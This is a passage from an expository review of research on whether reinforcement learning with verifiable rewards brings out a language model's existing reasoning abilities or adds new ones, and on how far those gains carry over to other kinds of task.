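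Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a much larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer and the reasoning were correct, and had another language model judge the reasoning several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, the GRPO variant. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because that exam took place after the base model's training cutoff.

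The result was less clear elsewhere. On MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and AMC 2023, the base model soon found properly reasoned solutions too, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge, an 8-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, may also more readily accept long, careful-looking solutions of the kind that reinforcement learning produces. The researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found it fairly reliable.

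It may seem odd that a reward for right answers would improve reasoning at all. Wen and colleagues showed that it should, provided that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a problem reason correctly, and these give the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed attempts give it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation is about 0.44. With GRPO and a large group of answers, the average advantage is then

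- (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ +1.46 for correct reasoning
- (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ −0.36 for flawed reasoning

Reinforcement learning makes correct reasoning more common on average, even though it still rewards some correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, properly reasoned solutions to AIME problems became more common within 20 steps, but progress was slow after that. Late in training the model got nearly all of the easier training problems right, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

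A model's written reasoning may have little effect on its answer, even when the reasoning is sound. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model by RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle, and on 19 of them the reasoning came to affect the answer less. On the puzzles where it had the least effect after training, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning first, worked about as well.

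A model can improve by learning a shortcut and then write reasoning that played no part in reaching its answer, so written reasoning doesn't always show what a model has learned. This is less likely on AIME, where the answers usually depend on long calculations.

### Training on one example or on wrong rewards

Training that could have taught a model very little can still raise its score sharply, which suggests that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang, Qing Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, which the model attempted many thousands of times. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same gain as from training on more than a thousand problems.

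Training on one problem can't teach a model the methods needed for hundreds of others, so the model must already have had them. Much of the gain also came from learning to present answers properly rather than from better mathematics. The researchers estimated that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points remained after subtracting that effect.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and compared the gains on MATH-500:

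| Reward for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues traced its effect to GRPO's limit on how far a single update can change a token's probability. This limit favours tokens that are already likely, so even random rewards can reinforce behaviour the model already tends towards. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, which is useful even though it can't run the code. It did this in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards.

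Llama and OLMo models, which lack the habit, gained little from spurious rewards and sometimes got worse. Qwen may also have seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, completed the rest word for word in more than half of the cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped.

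These experiments show that a large gain on a familiar benchmark can come almost entirely from bringing out abilities the model already had, but correct rewards may work differently on other models or on harder problems. Many studies of RLVR, including most of those in this dispute, rely on Qwen models, so results that also hold for another model family deserve more weight.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

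If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, a small intervention might get the same performance from the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several such interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the paper measured how much of this gain each intervention recovered.

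The most successful method generated the solution with the base model, but compared the two models' most probable next tokens at each position. When these matched, the base model generated the next token in its usual, partly random way. When they differed, which happened at only about 4% of positions, the method used the trained model's most probable token instead.

| Method | Pass@1 on AIME | Share of the gain recovered |
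|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same opening, plus the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's favourite token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The second row is an example of elicitation. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and giving the base model only the word "Alright" recovered a third of the gain. In the training text, "Alright" may often have come before patient, informal working. The third row also uses only the base model's own tokens, although the trained model identified where to use them. By this measure, about half of the gain came from things the base model already tended to do.

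The rest depended on the trained model's choices. These made up only 4% of a typical solution, but that is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything the base model writes after it. With these replacements, the average solution grew from about 3,200 to 6,200 tokens. In the successful solutions that the researchers examined, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings or reflective words such as "Wait".

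Simple rules couldn't reproduce these choices. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at places where the trained model often did, its score fell to 4.5%. The trained model had evidently learned when to stop and check, whereas the rule interrupted good reasoning as well as bad.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening, which makes a model's likely answers more likely without any training. Their method is designed to sample whole answers in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability the base model gives an answer. With two possible answers at 60% and 40%, sharpening changes the probabilities to about 84% and 16%. This improves accuracy if the more likely answer is right and lowers it otherwise. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses a reward that indicates which answer is right, so it can raise the probability of the less likely answer when that one is correct.

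On MATH-500, sharpening recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for two Qwen models and a Llama model. On AIME it gave no consistent gain and was no better than taking the most likely token every time. This is expected, because the most likely solution to a hard problem is often wrong. But the sampler also handled long answers poorly, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so a better sampler might do somewhat better. Even so, the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely responses more likely.

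The combined method also did well with many attempts. At 256, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the base model and the trained model each solved about 61%. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that training created new lines of reasoning, since the combination is a third system that uses both models at every token. But it does suggest that the trained model's own pass@k can understate what it learned, because the loss of variety hides some of the benefit.

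### Choosing among GPT-4's own solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI started from GPT-4's base model, before any RLHF. They trained it further on mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on some of its own correct solutions so that it would write in clear steps. They did not use reinforcement learning to improve it.

A model based on GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH. A separate reward model, trained on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, then chose the solution it scored highest for each problem. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The reward model could only choose from existing solutions, so the GPT-4-based model must have produced a correct answer to at least 78.2% of the problems.

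OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o, a newer model, scored 60.3% on MATH with a single attempt. A version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning could therefore solve many more problems in 1,860 attempts than its successor typically solved in one. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had a lot of ability still to be brought out, and it suggests that reinforcement learning on similar problems would have had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce. We can't tell from this whether training would have taken GPT-4 beyond what it could reach in 1,860 attempts.

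OpenAI had included part of MATH's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and the extra mathematical training also helped, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would perform on less familiar subjects. The correct choices also depended on human judgements, which were used to train the reward model to recognise a good solution. GPT-4 might not have been able to recognise one unaided.

### Training at the edge of what a model can do

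In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems to control exactly what the models learned in pretraining. Solving each problem meant calculating a quantity, such as the number of animals in a zoo, in a known number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining included only problems with 2 to 10 operations.

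They then used GRPO on problems of different lengths and measured pass@128. A program compared every step of a solution with the correct steps, so correct answers reached through wrong steps didn't count. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found with larger models. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both at that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably have this effect.

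Zhang, Neubig and Yue use the term "edge of competence" for the range of problem difficulty where reinforcement learning produces gains. On easier problems, pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) has no room to rise, and on harder ones the model has no successes to reinforce. Between these extremes, reinforcement learning can strengthen a method that then works on longer problems.

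A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data put the same kind of arithmetic in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The model saw only the simplest problems in that setting during pretraining. When these made up none or 0.1% of the data, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, which the pretraining data didn't include in that setting.

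In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how improving simple steps can make complex problems solvable. They invented four systems of rules, one based on a simplified cipher machine in which combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, and tested them on problems that chain two to five operations.

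Before training, a model failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Random guessing can't explain this, because a guess at a three-letter answer is right only once in 17,576 attempts. As in the experiments on long calculations, the success rate on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps.

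Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, though the Qwen models lost much less. Such losses would help explain why trained models sometimes fall behind their base models at large k.

### Starting earlier, or with a little help

Two papers from June 2026 suggest that a model's earlier training affects whether reinforcement learning extends the range of problems it can solve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. The copy saved after only 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) also rose substantially.

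The result was different when the researchers first fine-tuned the same model on worked solutions. Supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the worked solutions had already shown the model how to solve these problems, so reinforcement learning only made it more consistent. If so, whether reinforcement learning appears to add abilities depends partly on whether earlier training has already taught them.

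These gains are less certain than they look. Bansal and colleagues gave the base model eight solved examples in the prompt but tested the trained models without any, so part of the difference may reflect how well each model handled its prompt format. They allowed at most 32 attempts, and a base model often narrows the gap further with more. Some runs from the earliest copies also failed, and the headline figures exclude them.

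The same experiments support the idea that pretraining coverage matters. Reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining greatly increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the model four times larger without changing the data raised its starting score but not its gain.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to deal directly with problems that a model never solves. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and repeated these steps three times:

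1. Give the model up to 256 attempts at each training problem, to find which ones it solves rarely or not at all.
2. Choose 20 problems near the limit of what it can solve, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to them.
3. Run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

Averaged over the five models and three test sets, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely between models. The published scores imply that it raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model. These results fit poorly with a rule that RLVR always narrows or always widens a model's range.

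Reinforcement learning alone didn't produce the 9.8 points, because the training also used the teacher's solutions. The starting scores are suspiciously low. The distilled DeepSeek model scored 0.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, although Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. A limit on answer length or a problem with the answer format could explain that score, in which case Cai and colleagues may partly have measured how well their training adapted the models to the test conditions.

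### How far coverage explains the disagreement

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two sides have mostly studied different kinds of problem. The studies that found that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities used standard mathematics and programming tests, which resemble a lot of pretraining text, while those that found new abilities often used artificial tasks that appear rarely or never in that text. On this explanation, the base model can already solve most problems of a type common in pretraining if it gets enough attempts, so reinforcement learning mainly makes it more reliable. With rarer types, reinforcement learning can teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, provided that it has the basic skills and sometimes succeeds on problems of that type.

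Many of the results can be explained by how much room for improvement pretraining had left. Yue and colleagues tested fully pretrained models on familiar kinds of problem and found that pass@k didn't improve. Bansal and colleagues found gains on grade-school problems, which are also familiar, but their model had seen only a small fraction of the usual amount of text. Wang and colleagues used rules they had invented, so even single operations were new to the models.

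Pretraining coverage can't explain all the results. Contest mathematics is well covered, yet Wen and colleagues found that the model trained with reinforcement learning kept its lead on AIME when they checked the reasoning. Cai and colleagues found that the same training had opposite effects on Qwen and Llama models' results on the same tests. The models' pretraining data certainly differed, but so did their earlier post-training and probably the stability of the training runs.

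Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a "new" ability. A language model gives no text a probability of exactly zero, so they have to choose how many failed attempts to allow before saying that a model can't solve a problem. Wang and colleagues chose 128. But a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time would solve the whole problem at least once in 128 attempts only about 27% of the time, so their model may have failed some of the "unsolvable" problems by chance.

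The choice matters less as problems get longer. The table assumes that training raises the success rate on each step from 30% to 70%, that the steps are independent, and that the model gets 1,024 attempts.

| Steps in the problem | Chance of at least one success before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.6% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | about 1 in 28 million | 56% |

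The change in the model is the same in every row. It looks like elicitation on five-step problems, because the base model nearly catches up, but like a new ability on 20-step problems, because no realistic number of attempts would let the base model succeed. It is reasonable to say that training added no knowledge, since the base model could already do every step, and equally reasonable to say that the model can now solve 20-step problems it couldn't solve before.

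GPT-4 was weak at both MATH problems and planning with renamed blocks, but reinforcement learning may affect the two differently. Repeated sampling could often produce correct answers to the MATH problems, so training on such problems would largely have brought out an existing ability. Planning with renamed blocks was unfamiliar, and only a few of GPT-4's plans worked, fewer than 5%. If those successes were spread over many problems, this is the kind of task on which the controlled experiments found that practice can extend what a model can do.

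These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models had 100 million weights, and Bansal and colleagues' main model had a billion. Most of the others had between 3 and 12 billion, and the largest had 32 billion, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. A larger model with broader pretraining may have more existing abilities to bring out, but it may also be better at combining the skills that training improves, so it isn't clear whether greater size would shift the balance towards bringing out abilities or adding them. The training runs were also often short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

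## Whether the gains carry over to other kinds of task

Models trained on contest mathematics with reinforcement learning get better at new contest problems. If the gains also extend to planning, law or conversation, developers can improve a model broadly by training it on the tasks whose answers are easiest to check. Otherwise, the model needs training on each kind of task, and its ability across many kinds still has to come from pretraining.

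### Practised games with changed rules

One way to test a model on problems slightly different from its training problems is to keep the task and change a rule. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in this way on two tasks, using an 11-billion-weight Llama model that reads both images and text.

In the card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each number once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a jack, a king and two fives, 5 × 5 − 10 ÷ 10 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different solution, such as 11 + 13 + 5 − 5. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions in training and with turns such as "slightly left" in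 the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

Both kinds of training used the same amount of computation and began from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rules.

| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
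| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning also helped when the rules stayed the same but the scenery changed. Training the model this way on routes in New York raised its score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

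The paper's title reflects the collapse of the supervised models more than large gains from reinforcement learning. In the card game, the RL model still failed 85% of the time under the new rule. The navigation gain, from 80.8% to 91.8% accuracy per step, matters more than it seems because errors add up along a route. Over ten independent decisions, it would raise the chance of a perfect route from about 12% to 43%.

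The card-game gain also depended on feedback during each game, when a checker reported errors and the model could try again. Training added only 0.48 points under the new rule with one check per game, compared with 5.99 with ten. Reinforcement learning also didn't work from every starting point. Without any supervised fine-tuning first, the model rambled and every run failed. After too much fine-tuning, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

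Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that much of the supervised collapse happens because models learn to ignore parts of the prompt that never change in training. They trained a Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using example moves that were always called up, down, left and right. It solved 98% of new puzzles with those commands and none when the prompt renamed them. When they used the new names in the prompt but accepted only the old ones as answers, it succeeded 93% of the time. This showed that the model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names.

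When Lin and colleagues gave the commands different names in each training example, success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning to the examples raised it to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. The supervised model also solved 40% of the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning.

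This comparison was also unfair, but in the other direction, because the worked reasoning came from another model that had itself practised the puzzles with reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues report no RL run with varied commands. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also notes that Chu and colleagues used no long chains of thought in their supervised training. It adds that many such comparisons measure whether training damages existing abilities, not whether it adds new ones. The safest interpretation is that a model trained on one fixed rule may not learn to read the rule, and that varied practice can prevent this under either method.

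### o1 on the tests that exposed GPT-4

OpenAI's o1 models provide a test of transfer at a much larger scale, but a rougher one, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which problems they were trained on. A task that looks very different from mathematics and code may have been part of the training.

Blocksworld with renamed actions was among GPT-4's clearest failures. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave the same 600 problems to o1-preview. They also wrote a new version with random strings as names, in case the older renamed version had got into the training data.

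| Version | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 34.6% | 97.8% |
| Misleading names | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | no separate figure | 37.3% |

GPT-4 scored 4.3% when the prompt included one solved example, but without the example it solved only one problem. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading names back into the ordinary ones, it reached only 10%. When the names were random strings, o1-preview scored 37.3%, a large improvement over the earlier models the researchers tested, which solved nothing. Memory of familiar wording can't explain that improvement. But o1-preview still scored 60 points lower with random strings than with ordinary names, even though the logic was identical in all three versions.

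o1-preview also did worse on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. If the original problems averaged eight steps, a constant error rate per step would predict about 92% on 30-step problems, so its steps evidently became less reliable as the plans grew. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a limit on the model's reasoning length was partly responsible. Of 100 problems they altered to be impossible, o1-preview identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A conventional planning program solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

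Newer models do better on planning tasks that keep their ordinary names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks from a planning competition, more than the specialised planner Scorpion Maidu. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 20 of the benchmark's standard tasks and none after the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

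The letter-shifting cipher, on which GPT-4 did much worse when the hidden message was improbable, gave a similar result. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) found that o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of these tests but showed the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

This is what we would expect if reinforcement learning strengthens a method without removing the habits learned in pretraining. If that training multiplied the odds of success by ten for both likely and unlikely messages, GPT-4's success rate would rise from 51% to about 91% on likely messages and from 13% to about 60% on unlikely ones, leaving a gap of 31 points.

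Tests in obscure programming languages separate skill at designing algorithms from familiarity with the code. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single character. The code to print the letter A is `print("A")` in Python, but in Brainfuck it can be `++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`, which adds eight to a memory cell eight times, adds one more and prints character number 65. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) used Brainfuck and another such language, Befunge, to test GPT-4o and o1 on simple tasks such as sorting, with the full rules and explained examples in the prompt.

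*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) extended the idea to five obscure programming languages and five leading models. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but scores in the obscure languages ranged from 0% to 11% across all five prompting methods. Developers were by then routinely using reinforcement learning on code, so extensive practice in common languages had evidently not produced a skill that works in every language.

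The drop overstates the lack of transfer, because these languages are hard in themselves. Most human programmers would also need far longer to sort a list in Brainfuck, and one misplaced character can break the program. Changing the names in Blocksworld is a cleaner test because it adds no steps to the solution. On that test, o1-preview kept a substantial part of its ability.

### ARC-AGI and practice on similar puzzles

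ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle.

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle test, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of a non-public set of puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. But OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had no version trained without them to compare it with.

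People disagreed about whether o3's practice on the training puzzles matters. Those puzzles exist so that systems can learn basic ideas, such as symmetry and counting, and the test puzzles use rules that the training set doesn't contain. On that view, o3 used the training puzzles as intended. But the format was more familiar to o3, which had practised on hundreds of grid puzzles, than to GPT-4o, so comparing the two doesn't show what reasoning training on other subjects would have done. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI said that it hadn't trained this version on the puzzles, but this version also used less computation than the earlier one, so the difference between their scores doesn't show how much the practice helped.

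Scores have since risen so far that the test conditions matter more than the headline score. The foundation has verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original puzzles. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer and harder version, with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Neither score measures how much of the ability came from practice on similar tasks.

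### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), accepted for ICLR 2026, looked at transfer between whole subjects. It compared 18 published models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from. The comparison used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

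On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere, but eight of the 18 got worse even in their own subjects, and six improved outside them. One 7-billion-weight model trained on code gained 30 points in that subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-weight model from the same developers gained about 25 points both in its training subject and elsewhere. Such a large difference between closely related models suggests that the training sometimes changed how well a model handled the test format, as well as how well it reasoned.

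The small average gain on the kinds of task used in training may understate the benefit of reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues weighted each benchmark by its number of attempts, so the easy problems of GSM-8K counted for more than the AIME, where reinforcement learning usually helps most.

Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on knowledge-intensive tasks. Training in either mathematics or programming improved results in the other, but didn't help with law or medicine.

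Published models differ in too many ways to show what caused this, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own training. They started from a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained three copies with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one subject area:

- The mathematics model improved in mathematics and programming but got worse at knowledge-intensive tasks. Its overall change was +3.1 points in mathematics and −1.8 elsewhere.
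- The programming model improved at programming and got worse at knowledge-intensive tasks.
- The knowledge model improved in mathematics, held steady in programming and got worse on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks, although its rewards had risen during training.

The third result is odd, and it shows that "knowledge-intensive reasoning" covers more than one kind of task. Practice on a mixture of subjects doesn't teach a model the facts or conventions that a particular legal or medical test requires.

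The pattern held with a different algorithm, but it was weaker when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. During the original run, the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened before it levelled off, so longer training on the same problems didn't eventually spread the gains to other subjects.

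Hu and colleagues explain transfer by the similarity of the reasoning. They had one language model solve problems from every benchmark and another label each step of its solutions, for instance as planning, carrying out a calculation or checking. They then compared subjects with the Jeffreys divergence,

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two subjects, and J is zero when the shares are identical. J was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between programming and those tasks. The order fits the transfer results, but three comparisons are too few to establish the explanation. Missing knowledge would also account for much of the results, since training on algebra doesn't teach a model which drug treats a disease.

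These were small models, and the one in the controlled runs had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which left less for further training to add. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B instead and found much more transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the model's average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics tests and from 33.8 to 43.8 on 12 tests of other subjects.

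Nearly eight of those ten points come from three of the 12 tests, on which the base model started very low. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, it scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give, and training raised this to 45.7%. Because the training was in mathematics, the model presumably already knew most of what it needed to reach that score, but had failed to give its answers in a usable form. The gain was 3.5 points on a Chinese-language exam and 0.1 on a test of matching flights to a traveller's requirements.

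So the two studies' results conflict less than they appear to from their averages. Practice on mathematics can teach a base model general habits of answering that help with almost all kinds of task. Once a model has those habits, further practice mostly helps with tasks close to the practised subject.

Hou and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning could transfer as well as reinforcement learning if it had as many solutions to learn from. The usual comparison gives it one correct solution per problem, while their reinforcement learning run generated eight attempts at each. Supervised fine-tuning on about 138,000 attempts, including wrong ones, matched reinforcement learning on the other subjects. Training on a mixture did better still, but 90% of the mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning.

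They think variety is the reason. They had a language model label the methods in the solutions, and it found 138, most of them rare. Larger sets of solutions covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on the larger sets used those methods more often in other subjects.

### Tasks without an automatic check

A simple program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether advice to a grieving friend is good. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on the first kind of task helps with the second. They trained copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model with the same algorithm, using 5,000 prompts for each. They trained one copy on mathematics, with an automatic check, and another on open-ended conversation, with a reward model.

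| Test | Base model | Trained on maths | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training a small model only on mathematics improved its conversation, raising its Arena-Hard score by 38 points. The score is the percentage of comparisons a model wins against the March 2023 version of GPT-4, as judged by another language model. After training, the small model won more often than it lost, though this result depends on the judge as well as the models. The base model's very low starting scores suggest that part of the gain came from learning to give a complete answer at all.

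Training on more checkable questions didn't close the remaining gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, reached about the same conversation scores as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. When Yin and colleagues kept a set of multi-subject questions but replaced the answer check with a reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 35.1 to 47.8. An answer check doesn't reward tone or clarity, so training with one does little to improve them once the model can answer properly.

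The transfer from conversation to mathematics and code is more surprising. A model that had practised only conversation, without ever seeing a reference answer, did about as well on MATH-500 and HumanEval as the one trained on mathematics. On MATH-500, conversation training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%. Formatting errors had been only 1.8% before training, so better formatting doesn't explain the result. The mathematics-trained model did clearly better only on the AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests.

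This complicates the claim about similar problems. Some of what a model gains from practising mathematics is a general improvement that other practice could also have produced, and only the rest depends on the problems being similar. In these runs, 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains in mathematics and programming, whereas conversation kept improving with more. The gains from longer runs on harder problems, such as DeepSeek's, may depend far more on similarity, because the general improvement stops growing early.

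### Compared with the breadth of pretraining

Hu and colleagues' results in *Breaking Barriers* suggest that reinforcement learning improves models less broadly than pretraining does. OpenAI used more and better pretraining to get from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and scores rose in law, biology, programming and two dozen languages, though OpenAI hadn't chosen those subjects individually. The models in Hu's study practised mathematics through reinforcement learning and got better at mathematics and code.

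GPT-4.5 and o1 show the same contrast between broad gains from pretraining and more concentrated gains from reasoning training. None of these comparisons used equal amounts of computation, and the difference may be due as much to the data as to the method. A pretraining corpus contains legal judgments, recipes and chemistry lectures, whereas most of these RL runs used problems from one or two subjects. Hou and colleagues' finding about rare methods suggests that gains from more varied practice would carry over to more tasks, though General-Reasoner's conversation scores show that varied questions aren't enough if the reward doesn't measure what the new task requires.
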